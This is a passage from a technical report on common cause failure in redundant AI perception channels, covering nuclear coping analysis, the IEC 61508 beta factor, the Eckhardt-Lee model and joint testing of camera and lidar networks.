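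The supplier of network B may refuse to disclose its training data because the data are a trade secret. An analyst who then writes "no known shared data" is treating a lack of information as evidence of independence. An independent assessor could check for shared data without giving it to a competitor. The supplier could show the assessor its dataset records under a confidentiality agreement. Both suppliers could also compute a digital fingerprint of every image and let the assessor compare the lists. The comparison would reveal copied images, including slightly altered ones if the fingerprints are designed for that, but it would not reveal a gap that two separate datasets have in common.

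If the supplier rejects every check, the cautious choice is to assume that the data are shared and claim no independence for them. The maker has more influence over the supplier before signing the purchase contract than afterwards. The contract can require the supplier to disclose where its data, labels and starting model came from, and to report any change to them.

**An incomplete specification can be a common cause.** Suppose both teams receive a requirement to detect people who are "standing or walking". They collect separate data, hire different annotators and choose different backbones. Neither team records workers who crouch to scan a low shelf, because the requirement doesn't include them. Most rows of the inventory show nothing shared, but both networks miss crouching workers.

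Rewording the requirement for one team would not help if it still described the same behaviour. For aircraft, ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA do not accept that presenting a requirement as a diagram instead of text makes two functions independent. They look for functions that behave differently, preferably with a simpler alternative that uses fewer sensors. Network B could check whether the floor ahead is clear instead of looking for people. It might then detect the crouching worker even if nobody had thought of crouching workers. It would also stop for dropped packaging, so the maker would have to accept more false alarms. Someone who did not write the specification should also compare it with accident records and watch people at work in the warehouse.

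**Leaving components out of the inventory.** Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers often exclude components rated QM, which have no ASIL, from rigorous safety analysis. These can include image preprocessing units, AI accelerators and the data pipelines that feed perception models. They examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Its unintended activation was rated QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but a separate analysis under ISO 21448 identified a hazard that needed further assessment, with a flaw in what the model had learned as one possible cause. An analyst who lists only components with an ASIL would also miss a QM preprocessing unit that supplies images to two ASIL B networks.

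ANAC, EASA, FAA and TCCA warn that an analysis can be too coarse to reveal weak points or so fine that it misses how the parts interact. An inventory with a single row for "training data" could hide the fact that two datasets came from the same annotation vendor, and a list of two million images would not reveal it either. A useful row describes a decision, made by one person or company, that could be wrong for both networks, such as a labelling rule or the choice of recording sites.

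## Assuming that similar software fails together, as nuclear regulators do

An inventory of shared causes of failure cannot be proven complete, however long it is. Nuclear regulators largely avoid this problem by assuming that one software fault disables all similar channels just when the plant needs them, and by asking the plant's operator to show that the plant would cope.

The concern is older than digital control. In 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could disable several protection channels at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now oversees reactor safety, issued *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) as guidance for its staff who review applications for digital control and protection systems. Applicants do not have to follow it, but they must justify any alternative.

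The guidance takes this approach because, apart from a few simple designs, engineers cannot fully test a digital system or know every way it could fail. They therefore cannot predict how likely a shared design fault is, but they can calculate what would happen to the plant if one occurred.

### The defence-in-depth and diversity assessment

Defence in depth means several layers of protection, all of which must fail before people come to harm. In 2022, Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the NRC's commissioners to let applicants use estimates of risk to decide how much diversity a plant needs. In some cases, a plant might then need no diverse automatic system at all. The commissioners approved the change with edits in May 2023. Their policy has four points:

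1. The applicant assesses whether the plant can deal with common cause failures in the digital system. Riskier systems need a more thorough assessment.
2. The applicant analyses each assumed failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach or both. With realistic calculations, the analysis covers every event in the plant's accident analysis.
3. The applicant shows that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. If neither is possible, the plant needs a diverse means of protection.
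4. The main control room has displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, or the applicant proposes another approach that is equally safe.

"Realistic" here refers to the state of the plant. The analyst can assume typical power levels, temperatures and pressures instead of the worst permitted values, and does not have to assume a second, unrelated accident.

### Scoring diversity

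The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 research report (NUREG/CR-7007), offers a way to compare designs by grouping the differences between two systems under seven attributes: design, equipment manufacturer, logic-processing equipment, function, life cycle, signal and logic. "Life cycle" covers the people and organisations that develop each system, and "signal" covers the quantities each one measures.

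Analysts record how a design's redundant systems differ, and each type of difference has a weight. For example, pairing an analogue system with a digital one gets a higher weight than pairing two digital systems with different architectures. The design's diversity score is the weighted sum of these differences.

The NRC cautions that nobody has benchmarked this method and that a score should not be the only justification for a design. The score could be especially misleading for neural networks. Two networks from different manufacturers, with different architectures and chips, would earn points under several attributes even if they were trained on the same data, because training data is not one of the seven.

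### Two networks that check a reactor's sensors

Suppose a reactor shuts down automatically when its coolant pressure falls below a limit. Pressure sensors sometimes drift, so the operator adds a neural network to each of two protection channels. Each network predicts the pressure from other measurements, such as temperature and flow. If the sensor's reading differs too much from the prediction, the network treats the sensor as faulty and sends the prediction to the shutdown logic instead. Either channel can shut down the reactor.

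Both networks were trained on the same ten years of plant records, which contain no large leak. When a large leak occurs, the pressure drops in a way that does not appear in those records. Both networks reject the correct readings and report normal pressure, and the reactor keeps running.

The networks can block a reactor shutdown, so the system has high safety significance and needs a detailed assessment. A less rigorous qualitative assessment, which considers design features, development quality and operating experience, is enough only for less important systems.

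The operator does not have to analyse a common cause failure that it can convincingly rule out. It could do so by showing that the channels are diverse enough not to be vulnerable to the same failure, but these two networks share a gap in their training data. It could also test every possible combination and sequence of inputs. If each network reads ten sensors with 4,096 possible values each, there are about 10³⁶ combinations at a single moment. Testing those alone would take about 4 × 10²² years at a million tests per second.

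The NRC also accepts other methods if the applicant can justify them. Its example is a watchdog timer, an independent clock that puts equipment into a safe state when software stops responding. A timer would not help here because both networks keep responding with plausible values.

**Assuming the failure and looking for protection.** For each event in the accident analysis, the analyst now assumes that both networks hide the change in pressure. The operator can then rely on any of the following.

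| Protection | Main conditions | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing or new diverse system | Reliable enough, and unlikely to suffer the same failure | A conventional pressure switch qualifies if its signal bypasses the networks |
| Action by the plant's staff | Feasible and reliable in the time available, with unaffected displays and controls | Not acceptable if the displays show the networks' values |
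| Tolerable consequences | Radiation release and damage to barriers stay within limits | Possible for mild events, but needs a calculation for each event |
| Low added risk | Core damage and large early releases become only slightly more frequent | Depends on how reliable the remaining protection is |

The diverse system does not need the highest safety classification. Many plants already have a separate backup in case the normal shutdown fails, and the operator can rely on it if it responds to the same events. But if the backup gets its pressure signal from the two networks, it will fail when they do.

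The staff's response depends on what they can see. Suppose they have 20 minutes to respond to a leak and take 8 minutes to do so in simulator exercises. They have enough time, but they may not realise that anything is wrong if their screens show the failed networks' output. The manual controls must also connect to the equipment at a point that those networks cannot affect.

For disturbances that engineers expect during a plant's life, the radiation release must not exceed 10% of the guideline dose, and the coolant system must remain intact. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline dose, but the containment must remain intact.

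**Calculating the added risk.** The simplest risk calculation sets the probability of the common cause failure to 1. The NRC considers the failure insignificant if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ core damage events and less than 10⁻⁷ large early releases per year. If the plant needs this shutdown once in 100 years, and the remaining protection fails in 1 of 1,000 such cases, the increase in core damage is

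0.01 × 1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per year

This is ten times the limit. To meet it, the remaining protection would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

An applicant may use a lower probability for the joint failure but has to justify it, which would be difficult for these networks. Setting the probability to 1 avoids the problem, because the calculation then needs reliability figures only for the other equipment and the staff.

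The networks could also replace correct readings with falsely low ones, causing an unnecessary shutdown or starting the emergency cooling. The NRC asks applicants to analyse such actions as the start of an accident. It warns that staff may take longer to correct a partial response combined with a false indication of success than a complete failure. Analysts should therefore consider several plausible wrong outputs from a neural network, as well as the case where it produces no output.

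In this example, the simplest solution is to send the unaltered sensor signal directly to a conventional shutdown circuit and to a separate display. The networks can still alert maintenance staff to sensors that seem to be drifting, but they can no longer prevent a shutdown.

### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper contains neither requirements nor official guidance, but its advice fits the coping approach well. The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems.

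Confidence may therefore have to come from the design around the AI. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, showing that its failure would be tolerable, or providing another independent system that is reliable enough to deal with the failure. They also warn that people may stop checking an AI system that usually works well, and so no longer be an effective backup. An operator who wants to rely on staff in the sensor example would have to account for this.

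The joint paper mentions common cause failure only once, in relation to AI systems used at several reactor sites. If ten plants installed the same sensor-checking network, one gap in its training data could affect all ten. The paper also lists third-party AI and transfer learning as risks and explains that flawed data can cause errors in a system's output, but it does not connect any of these to redundant channels failing together.

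The NRC also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need clarification. According to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of NRC staff slides, the review found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, which include software for critical applications and periodic testing but not common cause failure. The review recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events and fail-safe design, all of which could help with the sensor example. The working group considered new regulations one of the least desirable options and suggested starting with specific uses such as online monitoring.

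Work in 2026 has concentrated on particular applications. ONR (2026) published the results of a seven-month project in which the regulator and industry explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification before wider deployment. The American Nuclear Society article *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an international exercise whose participants suggested independent checks of data and tight limits that keep AI within the conditions it was trained on. Such a limit could make the two networks pass on the real pressure readings during an unfamiliar leak.

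The joint paper, the NRC's list of gaps and the NRC's guidance on common cause failure do not name shared training data or a shared base model as a source of joint failure. A reviewer could still raise the issue under the NRC's existing criteria, which treat identical requirements as a possible source of common failure and bar diverse parts of a system from sharing engineering tools whose failure could affect both. Training records that define normal pressure act much like a requirement, and a shared training program is an engineering tool.

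A draft revision to NRC guidance could let operators install a new digital reactor protection system before NRC staff have reviewed its coping analysis. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the November draft would remove wording that seemed to stop operators from digitally modifying these systems, or replacing them with digital ones, under the NRC's rule on changes without prior approval. Operators would have to meet the rule's conditions. The draft was still open for comment in early December.

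### What the assumption saves and what it costs

The main advantage of this assumption is that nobody has to prove two similar networks fail independently. The operator still has to show that the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the networks, but this is much easier for a pressure switch, which has no training data, than for a third network.

The procedure is also less cautious than it appears, because it lets reviewers assume that diverse parts of the plant work as designed during the common cause failure. If an applicant wrongly classifies a second network as diverse, the analysis will assume that network works as designed even when both networks fail.

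The assumption is more pessimistic when the channels are less similar. In the ASIL D braking example, where the two networks shared half of their misses, treating them as a single network would overstate the danger by only a factor of two. The NRC's assumption is much more pessimistic because it supposes that both networks fail on the demand being analyzed, however well they performed in tests. Making a network ten times as reliable therefore doesn't improve the result of this part of the analysis.

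This caution requires extra equipment, which the operator must test and maintain and which can cause unnecessary shutdowns. The 2023 policy reduces this burden where the added risk is small.

Nuclear plants are well suited to the approach. They have a defined list of accidents to analyse, conventional instruments can measure many of the warning signs, and staff sometimes have minutes to respond. A driverless car on a city street has none of these advantages. If both of its networks miss a pedestrian, nobody can take over, and the consequences are unacceptable. The maker would have to include a conventional detector able to detect that pedestrian, or restrict where and how fast the car drives.

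The approach is more practical for a warehouse truck. Its maker could assume that both networks miss a person and rely on a soft bumper that triggers the brakes on contact. If the brakes act instantly and slow the truck at 1 metre per second squared, a truck moving at 0.5 metres per second stops within 12.5 centimetres, which a thick bumper could absorb. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres, so the truck would have to slow down wherever people might be.

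Aviation authorities already use part of this reasoning. They ask whether a single development error could defeat an independence claim, and they do not let applicants assign that error a probability. Before arguing for independence, makers in other industries could check, for each hazard, whether the remaining protection is sufficient when all similar AI channels fail. If it is, they do not need to know how often those channels fail together. Otherwise, they have to change the design or measure the joint failures.

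## Putting a number on common cause failure in hardware

For hardware, engineers can estimate how often similar channels fail together instead of assuming that they always do. They estimate the beta factor (β), the fraction of one channel's failures that also affect the other, and include those shared failures in the calculation. The best-known method for estimating β is in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, the part of the general standard that gives guidance on applying its hardware and software requirements.

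Suppose an offshore gas platform uses two cameras to watch for fires. Each camera has its own processor and neural network, and valves shut off the gas if either channel reports a flame. Fires are rare, so a broken channel can go unnoticed until the yearly test.

### From a failure rate to a failure probability

When either of two channels is enough to trigger the shutdown, the average probability that the system fails on demand is approximately

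PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

Here λ is the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing, and T is the time between tests. The first term covers independent failures. The probability that both channels have failed independently by time t after a test is about (λt)² if β is small, which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. The second term covers shared failures, which disable both channels at once and so behave like failures of a single channel.

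The full formula in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also accounts for repair time and for failures that self-tests detect. An eight-hour repair would increase the second term by less than 0.2% in this example, so the short version is accurate enough.

If each channel fails once in a million hours and T is 8,760 hours (one year), λT is 0.00876. If the channels are fully independent, the failure probability is about 2.6 in 100,000. With β at 5%, the probability is about 24 in 100,000, roughly nine times as high, and shared failures account for 90% of it.

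| β | Independent failures per million demands | Shared failures per million demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 1% | 25 | 44 | 69 |
| 5% | 23 | 219 | 242 |
| 10% | 21 | 438 | 459 |
| 15% | 18 | 657 | 675 |

A single channel would fail on 4,380 of a million demands. With β at 5%, adding a second channel can reduce that number by at most a factor of 20, however reliable the independent parts are. For functions that act rarely, SIL 3 requires fewer than 1,000 failures per million demands and SIL 4 fewer than 100. An engineer who ignored shared failures would conclude that the hardware meets the SIL 4 target when it meets only the SIL 3 target.

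### How the IEC checklist produces a value

Engineers seldom have enough data to measure β for a new system, so Annex D lets them estimate it from a checklist. The checklist in the 2010 edition has 37 questions in eight groups (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). Each measure against common cause failure earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β.

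For the platform's two processors, the table uses the scores for logic units in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), an early draft of the method.

| Group | Measures on the platform | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate cables, circuit boards and cabinets | 10 |
| Diversity and redundancy | Separate people and methods for testing each channel, separate people and times for maintenance | 4 |
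| Design and experience | Protection against overvoltage, components rated well above their load | 4 |
| Analysis | Check for common causes in fault analysis and design reviews, study of all field failures | 10 |
| Procedures | Staggered maintenance, circuit board repairs at a qualified centre | 3.5 |
| Training | Designers and maintenance staff understand common cause failure | 10 |
| Environmental control | Operation only in conditions covered by tests | 4 |
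| Environmental testing | Tests for heat, vibration, humidity and electrical interference | 20 |
| **Total** | | **65.5** |

The engineer then converts the total into β. Sensors and valves get higher values than logic units, partly because they often stand outdoors.

| β for logic units | β for sensors and final elements such as valves | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No minimum |
| 2% | 5% | At least 45 |
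| 1% | 2% | At least 70 |
| 0.5% | 1% | At least 120 |

The processors therefore get a β of 2%. *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, from exida, gives the same overall ranges, 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. A full calculation treats the cameras, processors and valves separately, but the worked example above used 5% for each complete camera channel to keep the arithmetic short.

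Failures that self-tests can detect get a lower value, βD. If a shared cooling fan stops, for example, one processor may overheat tens of minutes before the other. A self-test can detect the first failure and shut off the gas before the second. The checklist therefore divides the points into X, for measures that work better with frequent self-tests, and Y, for the rest. The score for detected failures is

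S = X(Z + 1) + Y

where Z is 2 if the self-tests cover at least 99% of faults and run more than once a minute. The platform has 32 X points and 33.5 Y points, which gives a score of 129.5 and a βD of 0.5%. To claim this value, the operator has to make sure that the system reaches a safe state before the second channel fails.

### The pass mark in ISO 13849-1

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine control systems, uses a simpler checklist. Two-channel designs must score at least 65 of 100 points for measures against common cause failure. Separation earns up to 15 points, diversity 20, and protection against electrical interference and contamination 25.

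Two identical channels get no points for diversity but can still score 80 and pass. This is reasonable for switches and relays, where dirt, heat and interference are common causes of joint failure. But a robot with two copies of one person-detecting network could pass too, even though both copies would miss the same people.

The failure calculation is still needed alongside the score. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a 2026 technical report on calculating dangerous failures per hour, includes a common cause factor among its inputs. It also assumes constant failure rates, a reasonable simplification for electronic parts in the middle of their life.

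### How well the values match field experience

The IEC acknowledged in its 1997 draft that it knew of no data for calibrating the method, so it based the tables on engineering judgement. Rao and colleagues object that the 2010 edition still does not explain how the IEC chose the points for each question.

Field data suggest that the usual values are too low for some equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They worked with the installations' staff to identify hidden dangerous failures and check which ones had a shared cause.

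| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Failures with a shared cause | Earlier handbook β | New suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

With β at 15% instead of 5%, the platform's failure probability would nearly triple, to 675 per million demands. The new values are uncertain too. Of 54 failed level transmitters, 13 failed in three shared events, one of which disabled nine at once. From these data, three accepted formulas give a β of 13%, 18% or 24%. The team also counted simultaneous failures of similar devices that did not back each other up, which may exaggerate β for redundant pairs. They did not estimate β for logic units because the installations had too few usable records.

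Hauge and colleagues also criticise the checklist for not being sensitive enough to improvements. An operator usually has to improve several scores before β changes. Moving the platform's two processors into separate rooms, for instance, would not lower their β.

### Why the number leaves out model errors

The beta factor is a fraction of a hardware failure rate. A frozen neural network does not wear out, so it has no such rate to multiply. Its errors are no more likely eleven months after the yearly test than the day after, and the test does not reveal them. If technicians hold a test lamp in front of both cameras and both networks report a flame, the cameras work, but the networks may still miss an unusual fire.

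IEC's draft limits the method to hardware for similar reasons. Software complexity has no fixed relation to the hardware failure rate, manufacturers mostly report hardware failures, and the authors did not think it feasible to model systematic failures such as software faults. They warn against treating the result as an overall failure rate that includes software.

Even for hardware, the draft calls the justification for tying shared failures to the random failure rate "tenuous". It defends the link on practical grounds. For example, unreliable equipment needs more maintenance, which gives technicians more chances to make the same mistake on both channels. Nothing similar connects a camera's failure rate to a network's errors. If the operator bought cameras that break half as often, the calculated number of joint failures would fall by about half, but the networks would still miss the same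 fires.

The checklist also gives almost no credit for the most important differences between two networks. Replacing one of the platform's two identical networks with one trained on different data would not change the score of 65.5. Using separate designers who never communicated could add 2 points, but β would stay at 2%. The allowance for self-tests does not help, because it assumes that one channel fails first and that a test detects the failure. When both networks miss a fire, they fail at the same moment and still pass every self-test.

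The third edition of IEC 61508 keeps this boundary. The title of Annex D in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 6 still refers to "hardware-related" common cause failures. The draft adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors. These could help an engineer who runs two networks on one chip, but only with failures of the chip.

Part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures, according to IEC's 2026 summary. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 put them in a mandatory annex with an open-ended table of initiating causes, so an analyst could list training data as one. Part 1 classes AI as a software technology and refers readers to outside guidance, according to IEC's 2026 summary of that part. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had published neither by early December.

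### How standards treat numbers for software

IEC 61508 handles software mainly by prescribing development techniques for each SIL. In the 1997 draft's example of a SIL 2 project, the recommended techniques include probabilistic testing, which estimates a failure rate from many representative inputs, and common cause analysis for diverse software. But the project's engineers used neither, and the draft gives no β for diverse programs.

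DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, says that separately written versions of a program may avoid some common errors, but that the degree of protection usually can't be measured. Developers therefore normally verify the software as thoroughly as its level requires, then treat a second version as extra protection.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) explains why neither approach suits neural networks well. The techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. In theory, statistical methods could fill this gap, but using them to evaluate safety software remains controversial.

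### Meeting the target while missing the fire

Suppose both of the platform's networks learned from the same videos, none of which shows burning methanol. Methanol burns with a pale blue flame that is hard to see in daylight, and both networks miss it every time. If 1 in 100 fires on the platform is a methanol fire, this gap alone causes both networks to miss 10,000 of every million fires.

The hardware calculation still gives 242 failures per million demands, within the SIL 3 limit of 1,000, but the true figure is above 10,000. Better cables, more frequent tests or a β of zero would barely lower it.

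The calculation covers only random hardware failures, so the operator has followed its rules. The standard expects software techniques to deal with other failures, but these techniques target mistakes in specifications and code. The training program may contain no bug, and the specification may correctly require the system to detect all fires. An assessor could therefore find both the calculation and the software records in order, even though neither includes the correlated error.

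### Extending the beta factor to AI

One way to close the gap would be to add questions about AI to the checklist. Rao and colleagues have made this easier by expanding it to 70 questions in ten groups, with a formula that can handle more questions. They cite AI as a reason to add further measures, but none of their questions covers training data, labels or pretrained models. One question is whether the channels use separately developed software, and the answer could be "yes" for two networks trained on the same data.

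In their method, each group counts for 1, 5 or 10 points, with more points for weaker protection. The formula is

β = (points / maximum points) × ceiling

The ceiling on β is 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on how strong the company's safety culture is. The example system, which protects against excess pressure, gets 56 of 100 points and has a ceiling of 10%, so its β is 5.6%.

Suppose an analyst adds an eleventh group for training data. If both channels learned from exactly the same data, the total becomes 66 of 110 points and β rises to 6.0%. If their datasets have nothing in common, the total is 57 of 110 and β is 5.2%. This difference of less than one percentage point is far too small when two copies of a network share every learned error.

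A heavier weight for training data would increase the difference, but the analyst would need evidence to justify the weight. The slides by Egawa and Mariani list ways to make AI channels diverse but don't assign them weights. The scoring also treats "not applicable" as a "yes". In the pressure example, separation gets full marks although four of its 15 questions do not apply. A supplier could likewise earn credit by marking a question about pretrained models as not applicable.

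A more direct approach is to define a separate β for model errors, as the fraction of one network's misses that the other shares. If each network misses a small fraction p of demands, the probability that both miss is then approximately

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

This resembles the correlation formula of Gottschalk and colleagues. In the earlier camera and lidar example, where the lidar failed in 30% of the camera's failures, β would be close to 30%, three times the highest value in IEC's table. For two copies of a network that receive the same image, β would be 100%. An engineer cannot look up this β by equipment type, because it applies only to one pair of networks in one operational design domain and may change when either network is retrained.

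Gleirscher and colleagues include model errors in the calculation for their train detector by assigning a probability to each channel's recognition errors, rather than relying on a checklist. They assume that development to SIL 4 has removed systematic failures from the rest of the software. Their miss probability of 0.0016 for a two-channel module assumes that the channels are fully independent. A β of 5% would more than double it, to about 0.0034.

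Until someone has measured β, it is more useful for calculating how much common cause failure a design can tolerate than for predicting how much will occur. If each of the platform's networks misses 1% of fires, and the operator applies the SIL 3 limit to hardware failures and model errors together, β for the model errors must stay below about 6.7%, which means the networks can share no more than about 1 in 15 of their misses. The operator would have to show this by testing both networks on the same fires.

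## Measuring whether AI channels fail together

Measuring how many errors two networks share requires running both on the same inputs and counting the joint failures. Few rules call for this test. EASA and ISO/IEC come closest, each in a single sentence.

### What EASA and ISO/IEC ask for

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways the agency expects to accept of meeting its objectives. One of them, MOC SA-01-9, deals with verifying the safety assessment. If a developer duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA wants the developer to take particular care to ensure that reliability actually improves, for example "by checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors".

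This goes further than most guidance because it concerns statistical as well as design independence. But EASA offers the check only as an example in brackets and does not specify how to measure the correlation, how low it has to be or which inputs to use. Taken literally, "uncorrelated" means a correlation of exactly zero, which no finite test can establish.

EASA gives more detail on the errors of a single AI component. When the safety assessment is quantitative, the applicant's metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs, with a margin for worse performance on new data than on training data. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. Pai likewise finds that current aviation guidance does not clarify how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety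 target.

The other passage is in clause 10.2.4 of ISO/IEC's 2024 report on AI and functional safety, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It allows developers who rely on redundancy to argue analytically that their networks have no common cause failures. They would support the argument by checking and testing the networks, and use simulation to show that no such failures occur.

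This passage also does not specify a metric, threshold or set of scenarios, and no simulation can prove that joint failures never occur. The next clause of the ISO/IEC report is more careful, explaining that testing gives only a confidence interval for an error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data in use.

Newer EASA texts may supply the missing metric for correlated errors. EASA's public summary of NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, does not mention such errors. However, the proposal's title, as given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that it includes means of compliance and guidance, where a metric would naturally belong. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says a second proposal is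 planned for 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific domains. Applicants should look for a metric in the full proposals and agree on one with EASA before testing.

A single limit on correlation would not suit every system. For two equally good channels that each fail with a small probability p, the highest tolerable correlation is approximately

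ρ = (target − p²) / p

where the target is the highest acceptable joint failure probability. If each channel misses 1 in 100 obstacles and the pair may miss 1 in 1,000, the correlation can be as high as 0.09. If each misses 1 in 1,000 and the pair may miss 1 in 100,000, the limit is 0.009.

It would make more sense for a regulator to set the target itself. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a number for acceptable risk. They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and that developers then verify statistically that their models meet it. Their proposal is for single models, but the same division of work would suit redundant channels.

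### Why separately built channels fail together

Two teams working in complete isolation can still produce channels that fail together, because some inputs are hard for both. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modeled this effect mathematically for ordinary software. They defined the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. For a neural network, one could estimate θ(x) by training many versions from different random starting values and measuring the fraction that get x wrong.

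If two versions are developed separately, the probability that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure probability under independence. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

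Consider two channels that each fail with probability 0.0001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The average failure probability is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0051

Squaring this gives about 2.6 joint failures in 100,000 demands. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

This is 2.5 joint failures in 1,000 demands, about 96 times as many. Nearly all of them come from the hard 1% of inputs.

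In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to channels built by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. The joint failure probability is then

P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike the variance, this covariance can be negative, for example if a camera performs poorly in glare and a lidar in fog. The two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

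The table applies both models to the example. Each channel fails on about 5,100 of a million demands in every row.

| Relation between the two channels | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Identical copies | 5,100 |
| Same inputs hard for both | 2,500 |
| Half of each channel's hard inputs also hard for the other | 1,250 |
| Independent failures | 26 |
| No input hard for both | 1 |

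In this example, the pair does worse than two independent channels would when more than about 1% of one channel's hard inputs are also hard for the other. A different sensor therefore helps most if it changes which inputs are hard.

Inputs can be hard for different reasons, which need different remedies. EASA distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge such as gaps in the training data, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data such as sensor noise. More recordings of overturned lorries could help two networks that both miss them, but not much if the lorry is only a few noisy pixels in both cameras. The developer would then need a different sensor or a lower speed.

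Both models assume that the versions share nothing that would make them fail together on a given input. A common base model or dataset violates this assumption and can move the pair from the second row of the table towards the first. The formulas also describe averages over all the networks that developers might have trained, so the joint failure probability of two particular networks can only be found by measuring it.

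### Running a joint test

The developer needs a common test set, in which both channels process the same events at the same time. A joint test has seven steps:

1. Define a demand and a failure, such as an encounter with an obstacle and no detection in time to stop.
2. Divide the operational design domain into conditions, and estimate how often each occurs in service.
3. Collect extra tests for hazardous conditions such as darkness, glare and partly hidden people.
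4. Run both channels on every test and record whether each succeeds or fails.
5. For each condition, fill in a two-by-two table of failures.
6. Calculate the conditional failure rate and the correlation, and test for independence.
7. Weight the results by how often each condition occurs, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the joint failure probability.

Suppose a developer tests a camera network and a lidar network on 10,000 obstacles in hazardous conditions.

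| | Lidar misses | Lidar detects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera misses** | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| **Camera detects** | 350 | 9,050 | 9,400 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

If the failures were independent, both channels would miss about 600 × 500 / 10,000 = 30 obstacles. They actually miss 150. The lidar misses 25% of the obstacles that the camera misses, but fewer than 4% of those that the camera detects.

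The same networks also face 10,000 obstacles in ordinary conditions. The camera misses 20 and the lidar 10, with none in common. Hazardous conditions account for half of the tests but, let us say, only 2% of demands in service. The estimated joint failure probability in service is therefore

0.02 × 0.015 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.0003

or 300 in a million. Without the weights, the result would be 150 in 20,000, which is 25 times too high. The weights are necessary because a test set that deliberately includes many rare hazards, as ISO/IEC suggests, no longer resembles the data in use.

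The upper bound is much higher than the estimate. The joint failure probability is at most about 1.76% in hazardous conditions and 0.037% in ordinary ones, with 97.5% confidence for each bound and at least 95% for both together. The weighted total is about 710 in a million. Half of this comes from ordinary conditions, in which the developer has seen no joint failures.

### Comparing the measures

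The table gives five measures for the tests in hazardous conditions.

| Measure | Result | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 1.5%, at most 1.7% with 95% confidence | Goes directly into the risk calculation | Needs many tests when joint failures are rare |
| Ratio to the independent figure | 5 | Shows how wrong it would be to multiply the two rates | Its highest possible value depends on the channels' failure rates |
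| Conditional failure rate | 25% for the lidar when the camera fails | Shows how much protection the second channel adds | Differs by direction, with 30% for the camera when the lidar fails |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.23 | Measures dependence on a fixed scale | Can be low even if the second channel adds no protection |
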